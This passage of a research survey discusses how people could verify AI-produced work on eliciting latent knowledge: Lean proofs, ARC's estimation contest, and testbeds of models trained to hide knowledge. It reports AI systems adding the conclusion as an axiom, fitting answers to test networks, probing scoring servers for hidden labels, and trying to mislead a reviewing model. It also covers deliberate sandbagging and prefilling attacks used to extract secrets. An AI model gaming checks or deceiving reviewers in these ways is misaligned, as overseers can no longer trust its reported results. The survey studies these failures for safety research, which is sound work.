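A formal theorem about ELK could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the AI system proves that whenever the predictor knows an answer to a question, the reporter gives an answer that the predictor knows. Whether this theorem is as good as it sounds depends on how the system defined "knows", perhaps several thousand lines earlier.

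The definition of knowledge might be too narrow. Suppose a predictor counts as knowing something only if one of its internal variables matches the truth in every possible scene. If real predictors spread what they know over many variables, none of them knows anything by this definition. The theorem then holds for every reporter, including one that always answers "the diamond is safe".

The definition might instead be too broad. Suppose a predictor knows an answer if some function of its internal state gives that answer and is right in every scene that people have labelled. The predictor's state includes the video, so if the labelled scenes are easy, the human simulator, a function that works out from the video what a person would believe, also qualifies. In a scene where someone has tampered with the camera, the predictor then "knows" both that the diamond is gone and that it is safe. Lean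 would still accept a proof that the human simulator meets the definition.

### Models that change the statement

AI systems sometimes produce the wrong statement. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave two older models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, 303 logic puzzles in English and asked them to work out in Lean whether each conclusion followed. They found no systematic cheating when a model translated and proved a puzzle in one go. Models that couldn't find a proof mostly reported failure, even under prompts meant to tempt them to cheat.

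The researchers then had the model translate the puzzle first and, in a separate step, prove the result without changing the translation. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts, often after an earlier attempt at the proof had failed. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. A program can catch added axioms fairly easily by comparing the file before and after.

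DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the puzzle at the start. In one puzzle, a premise was about winning at a certain place, and the conclusion was about winning at a certain event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as though it were about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning had included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Comparing the two files can't reveal an error like this, since both contain it. In another puzzle, the model turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the AI judge checking for such errors missed it.

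Newer models translate much better. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked various systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 (2025) produced code that compiled for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference came from real translation errors. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the improvement in the agent's compilation rate, but nearly half of that improvement came from statements that the judges rejected as unfaithful.

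| System | Statements accepted as faithful |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 21% |
| Agent built on GPT-5.2, with tools | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 83% |

(GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two newest models, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to accept the agent's statements.)

Even 83% seems to be an underestimate. The newest two systems produced 54 translations that compiled but that the judge rejected. Zhang and colleagues had stronger models review these, and the models classified only 4 as translation errors. That is about 1% of everything the two systems produced, although the accepted translations did not get the same review. The specification gap is shrinking fast for textbook mathematics, but each of these statements already had a fairly clear meaning, which the systems only had to preserve.

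### The Riemann hypothesis and the honest reporter

The gap is small for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians agreed on its statement long before anybody proved it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before Alpöge's proof. They weren't trying to make the hypothesis easy to prove, and Alpöge couldn't adjust the statement to suit the proof. With an ELK theorem, the same AI system might well supply both the statement and the proof.

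Other theorems require people to check much more.

| Statement | What people have to check |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | One line, using definitions that experts had already vetted |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions, largely outside Mathlib |
| Hodge conjecture | A statement that rests on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib |
| "The reporter tells the truth" | A definition of knowledge that nobody has written |

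The second row comes from the company Axiom's machine-checked proof of the theorem that lists all the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Xena's author had not met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it. This makes sense for a classification, because if a definition on the list described the wrong group, the right group would probably be missing and the theorem would be false. But a proof is much weaker evidence for a definition of "knows", because both of the bad definitions above made the theorem easier to prove.

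Reviewers can test a definition on examples, as Karazoupis did with the number 20. They could reject a definition of "knows" if it doesn't count a predictor as knowing that a thief has taped a photograph over the camera. This would catch some bad definitions quickly. But the number 20 works as a test because nobody disputes that 3 + 3 is 6. In less clear cases, people may not agree on whether a predictor "knows" something, so reviewers may have no answer to test against.

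People also have to compare the formal proof with the method that engineers will use. OpenAI had put its results about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, fully into Lean (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. They also proved that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is in a sense harder than the halting problem. People can still settle the meaning of a particular statement, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

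The mismatch matters little if you only want the theorem, because the Lean proof is a proof. It would matter a great deal for ELK, where engineers would probably build the training method from the written description. They would need to confirm that their code does what the theorem describes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, points to gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. For example, a proof might treat a network's parameters as real numbers, whereas computers round them, and numerical bugs occur in practice. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that proving an AI safe relative to a model of the world only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world.

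### Whether cheap proofs favour safety

Some alignment researchers nevertheless think that easily produced proofs will help safety research more than capabilities research. Developers have mostly improved neural networks by trying many things and keeping what works, with little help from theory. Safety requires something that works every time, which a proof can provide. On this view, AI systems are also improving faster at mathematics than at AI research, so there may be a period in which people can obtain rigorous guarantees about AI systems more quickly than those systems improve, and it would be a waste not to use it. Guarantees would be most useful if alignment turns out to be hard, so the worst-case approach to ELK should benefit more than most research.

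Critics reply that there are hardly any well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much. In most fields, they argue, stating a problem in precise mathematics is most of the work of solving it, and nobody has a general method for that. An AI system might prove almost anything that people can state and still be poor at inventing the right concepts. Others doubt that theory helps safety more than it helps capabilities, since a better understanding of how networks learn could also help developers train more powerful ones.

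The optimists respond that having proofs that are easy to get helps with concepts too. A philosopher or game theorist can propose a definition, find out what follows from it almost immediately, and revise it if the consequences are absurd. They compare this to how cryptographers use both proofs and intuition to gradually decide which unproved assumptions to trust. They concede that some problems are close to a usable formal statement and others are far from one, with properties of minds among the farthest.

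The critics seem to have the stronger case about ELK as a whole, because what a predictor knows is such a property. Miranda is more hopeful and sees no reason in principle why people couldn't formalise even love. But even if that is eventually possible, reviewers need a definition before they can rely on a proof.

Proofs that AI systems can produce quickly could still help a lot in finding the right definition of "knows". When someone proposes a definition, an AI system could try to prove that a human simulator counts as honest under it, or that no predictor knows anything under it. Either proof would be a good reason to reject the definition, and reviewers could check the proof in Lean. They could reject bad definitions much faster this way than by argument alone, though a definition that survived could still be wrong.

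## Scoring theoretical progress with a contest

People can sometimes check theoretical work without a proof by scoring its predictions. For instance, anyone can test whether an estimator built on ARC's ideas predicts a network's average output more accurately than running the network does. In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, turned this test into a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge. ("White-box" methods can use a network's weights, while "black-box" methods use only its outputs.) The organizers encouraged entrants to use AI systems as much as they liked. With a score like this, a reviewer could accept or reject an AI-written estimator without reading it, provided the score measured the right thing.

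### Beating random samples

A mechanistic estimate is a prediction of a network's behaviour deduced from its weights, without running the network on sampled inputs. The rival method is to feed the network *N* random inputs and average the outputs. If a single output has variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>, this average has an expected squared error of

*σ*<sup>2</sup> / *N*.

With *σ*<sup>2</sup> = 1 and 10,000 samples, that is 0.0001, which means a typical error of 0.01. Reducing the typical error to 0.001 would take a million samples.

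Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, describe the estimator that ARC wanted entrants to improve on. It summarises the values inside a network by their cumulants, a series of statistics. The first cumulants are averages, the second are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. The method goes like this:

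1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which follow a bell curve by assumption.
2. Multiply by a layer's weights, which changes the cumulants according to an exact formula.
3. Apply the layer's activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. The formula for this step has infinitely many terms, so keep only the first few.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer, then read off the average output.

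Tracking more orders of cumulants gives a more accurate answer on wide networks but takes far more computation. For a fixed number of layers and small enough *ε*, Wu and colleagues proved that their best version reaches a squared error of *ε*<sup>2</sup> on a network of width *n* in time proportional to *n*/*ε*<sup>2</sup>, while sampling needs *n*<sup>2</sup>/*ε*<sup>2</sup>. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used standard ones. At width 256, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the versions that tracked the most orders did worse than sampling.

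The estimator did especially well on rare events, which are ARC's main reason for wanting one. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated the probability of events around a hundred times rarer than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error below 30%. A sampler with that budget would usually see no such event, and would do better on average by guessing zero.

### AlgZoo and surprise accounting

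These results are for networks with random weights. ARC has also tried to score explanations of trained networks, using AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks it released in early 2026. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC believed that it more or less fully understood one with 32 parameters, but it had failed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

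ARC used two measures of understanding. One is the squared error of an estimate made with a given amount of compute. Someone uses their explanation to estimate a property of the network, such as its accuracy, and compares the error with that of a sampler given the same compute.

The other is surprise accounting, which measures an explanation in bits. You add the bits needed to state the explanation to the surprise that remains once you have it. Suppose a network outputs 0 on all 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs. If you have no explanation and treat each output as a coin toss, each one surprises you by one bit, for a total of 1,024 bits. Now suppose you learn that the last neuron has such a negative offset that no input can overcome it. If stating this takes 40 bits and removes all the surprise, the total drops to 40. Listing all the outputs would also remove the surprise, but the list takes 1,024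 bits, so memorising the answers doesn't reduce the total.

Surprise accounting is closer to what people usually mean by understanding, but it requires people to agree on how to count the bits. The contest used squared error against compute, which a computer can measure without such an agreement.

### The rules

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains the motive for the contest. ARC would like to know whether a highly intelligent AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system on a huge number of inputs may not answer this, because the system might not be fooled by staged opportunities to misbehave.

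The contest task was much simpler. Entrants wrote a program that received the weights of a random network of width 256 and returned the average output of each final neuron. The networks had 8 hidden layers in a warm-up round and 32 in Phase 1, which opened in June. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), each program could use 2.72 × 10<sup>11</sup> arithmetic operations per network. One run of a 32-layer network takes about 4.2 million operations, so the limit was enough for roughly 65,000 samples. The organisers obtained the reference answers by sampling with about 15,000 times as many operations, or roughly a billion runs per network.

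In the main rounds, the score was

squared error × max(0.1, *C*/*B*),

where *C* is the computation used and *B* is the budget. Lower is better. Plain sampling can't improve its score by using more samples, as long as it spends at least a tenth of the budget. If each run costs *c*, then *N* runs score (*σ*<sup>2</sup>/*N*) × (*cN*/*B*) = *σ*<sup>2</sup>*c*/*B*, whatever *N* is. An entrant therefore had to get more accuracy out of each operation.

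Phase 1 offered $50,000 in prizes and Phase 2 $100,000. Prize rankings depended on rerunning selected entries on new networks, which AIcrowd generated from a secret seed so that nobody could prepare for them.

### Well-chosen inputs win Phase 1

ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to be mechanistic. The most detailed account of what entrants did comes from a participant, jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, who compiled the public write-ups with help from a language model. Plain sampling scored about 6.47 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. These entries give an idea of the range:

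| Entrant | Method | Score compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| ednacob | Unpublished | 35 times better |
| Team Puffi | Fixed inputs, with an analytic correction | 7 times better |
| Team Puffi | Mechanistic, with an improved treatment of fourth cumulants | 2.6 times worse |
| keenanpepper | Partly learned, with no sampling | 3 times worse |

The successful published methods mostly still ran the network, but on carefully chosen inputs. The contest's networks have no constant offsets, so doubling an input doubles the output, and only the input's direction needs testing. Four teams independently built the same set of 66,048 directions, which consists of 129 groups of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, plus the opposite of each direction. Any two directions from different groups are within about 4 degrees of perpendicular, so the set covers the possible directions very evenly.

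Team Puffi's mechanistic estimator was an advance on Wu and colleagues' method, with 77% less error than their third-order version on the same networks. Its error was still 7.94 times that of the fixed inputs.

One entrant, Kellen Heraty, proved that the fixed inputs are close to the best of their kind. For an idealised, infinitely wide version of the networks, no other fixed set of at most 66,048 directions with non-negative weights can reduce the error measure by more than about 0.02%. This is a good theorem, and it gave entrants a reason to stop looking for better fixed sets. But it concerns how to spread points around a sphere, and the same points work for every network, so entrants can use them without learning anything about a particular network's structure.

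### Faults in the scoring

One entry scored more than 400 times better than plain sampling and another more than 6,000 times better, far more than any published technique could explain. AIcrowd removed both in its final public rescoring of Phase 1, which, as jamesrahenry noted, left their methods unexplained. The method behind the top remaining entry, by ednacob, was also unexplained.

Other faults had clear causes. The software that tallied operations counted the multiplications in one kind of large calculation but not the additions, so an entrant could run about twice as many samples as the budget should have allowed. An entrant called mliston disclosed the fault and said that it invalidated their own best public score. Another entrant was using GPT-5.5 to write an estimator. By asking a second model to audit GPT-5.5, the entrant found that it was fitting its answers to the public test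 networks.

In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a third participant, marius_binner, pointed to an entry that used exactly the same number of operations on every private test network but varying numbers on the public ones. That looked very unlikely to be chance. The organisers replied that the prizes would depend only on new networks.

Testing on new networks is a good defence against memorised answers but not against counting errors, because the same software counts operations in the rerun. ARC had warned from the start that the counter was "definitely hackable", and the organisers planned to fix reported faults and rescore the affected entries. A reviewer who accepts an AI-written estimator on its score has to trust this software, much as someone who accepts a Lean proof has to trust the kernel. The contest's software was newer than Lean's kernel, and hundreds of programs were competing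 on scores that could be improved by exploiting its faults.

### Changing the network in Phase 2

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) says they did this because the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling, and the new shape would make methods based on cumulants more competitive. Entrants also had to do all their computation through the official counter. In Phase 1 they could use other software, but the time it took counted against them.

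The mechanistic methods did far better this time. *Everything we tried*, published in September by the entrant 504aldo, describes an estimator that ranked tenth out of 139 on the public leaderboard without ever sampling the network. It scored 5.4 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, while plain sampling scored about 1.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, more than 200 times worse. Claude wrote all the code, and 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to keep.

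Which kind of method is better depends on the shape of the network. jamesrahenry tested several widths and depths and found that plain sampling caught up with a cumulant method at under 24 layers when the width was 64, but only at 48 layers or more when the width was 1,024. At the size used in Phase 1, the two were about level on the median network. This fits Wu and colleagues' theory, which predicts that mechanistic methods do better than sampling on networks that are wide enough for their depth. Phase 2 is therefore evidence for the theory, and Phase 1 is only weak evidence against it. But the organisers could largely decide which approach won by choosing the dimensions, so someone who saw only one phase's leaderboard could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

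All these figures come from public leaderboards and entrants' own measurements. AIcrowd was still rerunning Phase 1 entries when Phase 2 opened. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published final results for either phase.

### Whether the scores brought understanding

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted ideas it could apply to harder networks, and was unsure whether strong entries written mainly by language models would provide any. It therefore set aside a fifth of the prize money for the best algorithmic contribution, which people would judge. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favours mechanistic ideas over heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque AI-written code. Entrants who submitted a language model's explanation of why their code worked had to say whether they had checked the explanation.

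Keenanpepper's Phase 1 entry shows why those rules were sensible. Keenanpepper, who credited Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, designed the estimator around a learned component called an attention closure and ran about ninety experiments on it. When they then tried deleting the component, the predictions changed only in the fifth significant figure. Removing it would have improved the score by a factor of 1.3, because it accounted for 61% of the computation. The entry's score was therefore not evidence for the idea behind the attention closure.

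A method can also be accurate because its mistakes cancel out. Another entrant, trim_qewas, replaced the internal variances of a tuned estimator with the true values, which made the final answer 8.5 times worse. The other parts of the estimator had adjusted to the wrong variances, so the estimator predicted well without accurately describing what happened inside the network.

504aldo's entry is a more encouraging case. The full fourth-order calculation took too much compute, but Claude and 504aldo found that the part they needed was nearly proportional to the covariances, with one constant for each layer. This shortcut roughly halved the squared error with almost no extra compute. Nobody knows why the relationship holds, and 504aldo labelled Claude's explanation as unvalidated. When another entrant looked for the same pattern in their own estimator, it was almost perfect in the first layer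 but had nearly vanished by the fifteenth. That entrant had measured a different quantity, and 504aldo's post had confused two versions of the covariances. The shortcut still works, and people now know more precisely what needs explaining. The score was the same throughout, so they learned this by reading each other's work.

Much of the remaining improvement had little to do with theory. Over its last four versions, 504aldo's estimator improved its score by about 30% with no change in accuracy, mainly by multiplying matrices with fewer operations. A user of the published code gained another 3.5% by changing a single number, the block size at which this faster multiplication stops. One commenter counted 13 exact copies of the entry under other people's accounts. (504aldo was delighted.)

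Entrants' methods also converged, as proposals had in the ELK prize. Andrei Bulzan, who used billions of tokens of language model output and reported editing no code by hand, suggested that the models might be leading people to similar constructions. If so, four teams building the same set of directions is weaker evidence for that choice than four independent discoveries would be. This hardly matters here, because Heraty's proof also supports the choice.

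### A formal stand-in for "mechanistic"

ARC had meanwhile tried to find an exact property that distinguishes mechanistic estimators, so that AI systems could search for them without anyone judging the results. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcome.

The property was a finite cumulative squared error. Roughly, you add up an estimator's squared errors at budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. For random sampling the total is

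*σ*<sup>2</sup>(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …),

which grows without limit. An estimator whose error shrinks only slightly faster can have a finite total. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator with a finite total, and it found examples for several kinds of problem. If the conjecture had been true, an AI system could have looked for any estimator with a finite total, in the hope that it would turn out to be mechanistic.

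After about six months, just as ARC was about to release the work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC verified in Lean. The counterexample refutes one version of the conjecture and makes the general version very likely false. ARC's researchers studied it until they were confident that it was a fundamental obstacle and not a loophole in the wording. They regard it as only weak evidence against the matching sampling principle, ARC's broader conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always at least match sampling.

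The contest had already exposed another problem with the stand-in. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their inputs evenly instead of drawing them at random, often beat sampling in the same way. Phase 1's fixed directions are one such method. So an AI system told to find estimators with this property might well return a clever way of choosing inputs, and people would still have to read it to see whether it was mechanistic.

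Hilton and colleagues call the effort a strategic mistake, even given what they knew when they started. It took about a person-year, and they think they should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since put more work into concepts, writing and infrastructure. That seems the right response when AI systems can settle an exact question quickly but people are still unsure which one to ask.

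### From random networks to the vault

The contest did not include the networks on which sampling is most likely to fail, which are those that behave well only on the inputs people test. Its networks have random weights, so an estimator can assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones without losing accuracy. Someone who knew the 66,048 standard directions could train a network to behave well on exactly those, and the best published methods of Phase 1 might then be badly wrong about it. A future contest could include networks built to fool the entrants. Wu and colleagues list such networks as an open problem and expect that an estimator would need information about how the weights were selected.

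Estimation is already difficult for ordinary trained networks. Wu and colleagues used their estimator to train a small network, adjusting it to reduce its estimated error instead of its error on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than the usual method, possibly because the estimator is only reliable for random weights and training makes them less random. The plan to record structure during training is meant to deal with this. But by June 2026 the Alignment Research Center had not fully understood a single non-trivial example of such structure, and one of its researchers wrote that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

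Another difficulty is that the contest's inputs follow a known formula, but nobody has a formula for the footage from a vault's camera. One approach is to assume a general form for the data, fill in its details from real examples, and do the rest mechanistically. For instance, if the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown average, you can estimate the average from examples and then calculate the network's expected output. This often works better than running every example through the network, as long as the assumed form is right. Camera footage would need a far more complicated form, and a reviewer would have to judge whether it left out situations that matter.

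Someone also has to specify what the estimator should estimate. In the contest, it was a neuron's average output. To make an AI system safe, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would need a mathematical function that rates how good the system's outputs, or their effects on the world, are. ARC's researcher considers this the most neglected part of the agenda.

Even then, nobody could score the estimator on ELK itself. The contest worked because the organisers could get nearly exact answers by running each network about a billion times. If a catastrophe has a probability of 10<sup>−18</sup>, a billion runs will almost certainly not produce one, and an estimate of 10<sup>−15</sup> would score as well as the correct one. Reviewers could at least test the estimator on more common events and hope that it stays accurate on rarer ones. But if they ran the vault's predictor a billion times, they still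 wouldn't know in which of the billion predicted videos the diamond was really there. Labels from people watching the videos wouldn't help, because a human simulator would match them perfectly.

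## Testing on models whose hidden knowledge is known

Experimenters can get around the missing labels by training a model to know some fact and conceal it, then checking whether a proposed method recovers the fact. A testbed is a set of such models, together with questions and a scoring rule. If an AI system proposes a method that supposedly gets the truth out of any model, a reviewer can try it on a testbed in a few days, and it may well fail.

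Building a testbed takes four steps:

1. Plant something in a model, such as a fact, a bad habit or a concealed goal.
2. Train the model not to reveal it.
3. Check that the model still has it.
4. Have somebody who doesn't know the answer apply the method, and compare their success rate with what they manage without it.

The third step is easy to forget. No method can recover knowledge that the training destroyed, so without this check, a method's failure is not evidence against it.

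The approach goes back to at least 2023, when one group trained "quirky" models that answer wrongly in certain contexts and another published benchmarks for detecting tampered measurements, a task closely related to the vault problem. Researchers still use the quirky models. For example, *MechELK* (2026) tests an elicitation method on them with 1,200 factual questions.

### A model that hides what it knows about its user

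Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of secret-keeping model in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One knows whether its user is a man or a woman but denies knowing.

The researchers started from Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model from Google. The training data had 500 first-person questions on subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that suited a woman (or, in a second version, a man). Nothing in the data stated the user's gender, so the model had to work it out. Further examples taught it to deny this knowledge when asked. To check that it had learned the secret, they asked it questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender. The original model did no better than chance. The trained model did about as well as the original did when told the gender.

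A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, then played the auditor, standing in for people who oversee a system more capable than they are. It knew that the secret was the user's gender, and it got one guess per trial. The researchers used 100 ordinary prompts and 100 direct ones, which tried to make the model confess, and collected ten responses to each. As a baseline, the auditor saw only the prompt and the response. The methods under test gave it something extra:

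- With prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model has to continue.
- With persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. The secrecy training mostly taught it how to behave as an assistant, so it may be less careful when it writes as the user.
- White-box tools pick out words or concepts from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

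On the direct prompts, prefilling and persona sampling let the auditor name the gender more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The white-box tools also beat the baseline, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without representing its secret internally, which leaves the tools nothing to detect. On the ordinary prompts, the white-box tools helped only when applied to the trained model, not the original, so they were detecting the secret.

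Prefilling worked just as well on the second model, which secretly follows encoded instructions. On the third, which gives hints about a secret word, hardly anything worked until the researchers asked for the word in another language.

Reviewers should be careful about how much credit they give prefilling. It works here because the secrecy training left a gap, and developers of a different model, or the model itself, might close that gap.

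### AuditBench and harder targets

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, closed much of that gap by training their models not to reveal their planted behaviours under prefilling and other attacks. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and passing off fake solutions to impossible coding problems as real ones. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents that described it or with conversations that showed it. They also used two kinds of secrecy training, the stronger of which explicitly penalised confessions. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

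An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then listed ten guesses about what the model was hiding. A run succeeded if another AI model judged any of the ten guesses to be right. The investigator did 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus an assistant model that writes many texts for the target to complete | 58.0% |
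| Chat, plus an assistant model that writes many prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus "steering" the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering made the investigator perform worse, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator then searched for them. A method for eliciting knowledge can therefore fail by producing false confessions as well as by missing true ones, and a testbed that scores only recovered secrets would not detect the false confessions.

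A low score can also be the investigator's fault. For the model that faked coding solutions, one white-box tool found features about the input format of programming competitions. This was a very good clue, but the investigator mostly responded with generic questions about puzzles. It also never used a basic text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered one. Before concluding that a method has failed, a reviewer would need to check whether a more skilled investigator could have made it work.

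Two months later, *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reported better results on AuditBench than any earlier white-box or black-box method. An introspection adapter is an add-on that trains a model to describe behaviours it has learned, which makes it one of the closest things so far to a reporter. The researchers trained it on models with known behaviours, then applied it to models with different behaviours. The vault's designers hoped to do roughly the same with easy and hard scenes, but here people knew the right answers in both cases.

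Human auditors have played similar games. In one, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In another, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the auditors couldn't identify the deliberately underperforming models with black-box access alone. The researchers report no detection rates because they had only ten models and one team of auditors. They also warn that a method's success after the answers are revealed isn't strong evidence that it would have worked beforehand. A reviewer should therefore freeze every detail of an AI-written method before anyone learns what the test models are hiding.

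The hardest targets so far come from Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They argue that if a model reveals its hidden knowledge after a few follow-up questions, eliciting it shows mainly that the model was a weak target. They want a test model to withhold answers only where its overseer would also fail, to keep withholding them under pressure, and to retain the knowledge it withholds.

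Their own model looks for flaws in computer code. It reports the kinds that a weaker model can usually find but not the kinds that the weaker model usually misses, even though its private reasoning identifies them. It therefore behaves much like a human simulator, with the weaker model in the role of the human. Most earlier models revealed their hidden knowledge after repeated questioning or a little further training, even on unrelated chat. None of the prompting methods worked on this one, and much more training was needed to undo its behavior.

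The case is still artificial. Finke and colleagues defined "hard" by the category of flaw, so the model may have learned which categories to keep quiet about without learning anything about what its overseer knows. Its written reasoning also contains the withheld answer, so anyone allowed to read that reasoning could find the answer there.

### AI researchers working against a score

AI systems can use a testbed to do elicitation research themselves, because it gives them a score to improve. The main experiment of this kind is reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026), in which AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only the labels of a much weaker one.

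This task resembles ELK, because a strong model that trains on its supervisor's labels may learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes. The researchers kept the correct labels to themselves for scoring. Let *w* be the weak model's accuracy, *c* the accuracy of the strong model when it trains on correct labels, and *s* its accuracy under the method being tested. The score is the "performance gap recovered",

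(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

For example, if *w* is 60% and *c* is 80%, a score of 0.23 means the strong model reaches 64.6%, and a score of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4%.

The agents worked mainly on predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, running their own experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. Together they used 800 hours and about $18,000. The comparison slightly favors the agents because they could submit unlimited answers to the scoring server, and Wen and colleagues concede that the test set effectively served as a validation set.

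One of the agents' methods scored 0.93. It looks inside the strong model for a signal that stays consistent when the two replies swap places. If the signal assigns 90% probability to reply A over reply B, it should assign 10% to B over A. The method gives more weight to training examples on which this signal and the weak model agree.

The method makes clever use of what the strong model already knows, but a breaker could object to it as a worst-case method without running an experiment. A person fooled by a rigged camera will say that the diamond is safe and deny that it is gone. Those answers are consistent, so a human simulator's would be too. The method scored well because the consistent signal mostly happened to be the accurate one in these models and on this data.

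### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak model. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some worked out hidden labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the result that happened to score best.

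None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The researchers wrote that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours. Some of the shortcuts even worked on test questions from a different source, which usually expose them. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), states that the team detected and disqualified the offending entries. It also describes the task as "unusually well-suited to automation" because the task has a single objective score.

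Wen and colleagues tested whether honest methods carried over to other tasks. They could adjust settings for the new data but could not change the methods.

| Where they applied the method | Best method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Coding | 0.47 | Made matters worse |

Even 0.47 was about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved on coding. But when the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained only half a point, within the noise. The summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, whereas the technical account describes one that had scored 0.78. The researchers suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely. They also think the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

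Later results were better. In August, Chen and colleagues found that their agents' fixes for known kinds of misbehaviour still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, and when Chen and colleagues tried using only one, the result didn't generalise. They confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. In most of these cases the agent re-ran the same method to get a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI model that reviewed its proposals. No cheating attempt became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

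AI systems can already do good elicitation research when somebody else knows the answers. Wen and colleagues report that people needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them, which is encouraging for the bootstrapping argument. But they were verifying that a method worked on particular data, and they had a number to help them.

### What a pass proves

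A worst-case method is refuted if it fails on even one test model, provided that the model really has the knowledge and the tester applied the method competently. Reviewers can therefore reject an AI-written solution with little effort and without having to agree about abstract scenarios.

Passing is much weaker evidence about a worst-case claim than failing. If a method succeeds on all 56 AuditBench models, and those models were random draws from a larger population, the reviewer could be 95% confident that the method fails on at most 5.2% of that population, since 0.948<sup>56</sup> is about 0.05. But the 56 models share 14 behaviours, and if only the behaviours count as separate draws, the limit rises to about 19%. Neither figure applies to future systems outside that population, and a worst-case claim allows no failures.

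Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a theorem that makes the problem more precise. They imagine an evaluator who rewards whatever answer the evaluator believes to be true. An "evaluation simulator" is a system that gives those answers, as a human simulator does when the evaluator is a person. They show two things:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that scores as well as possible is an evaluation simulator.
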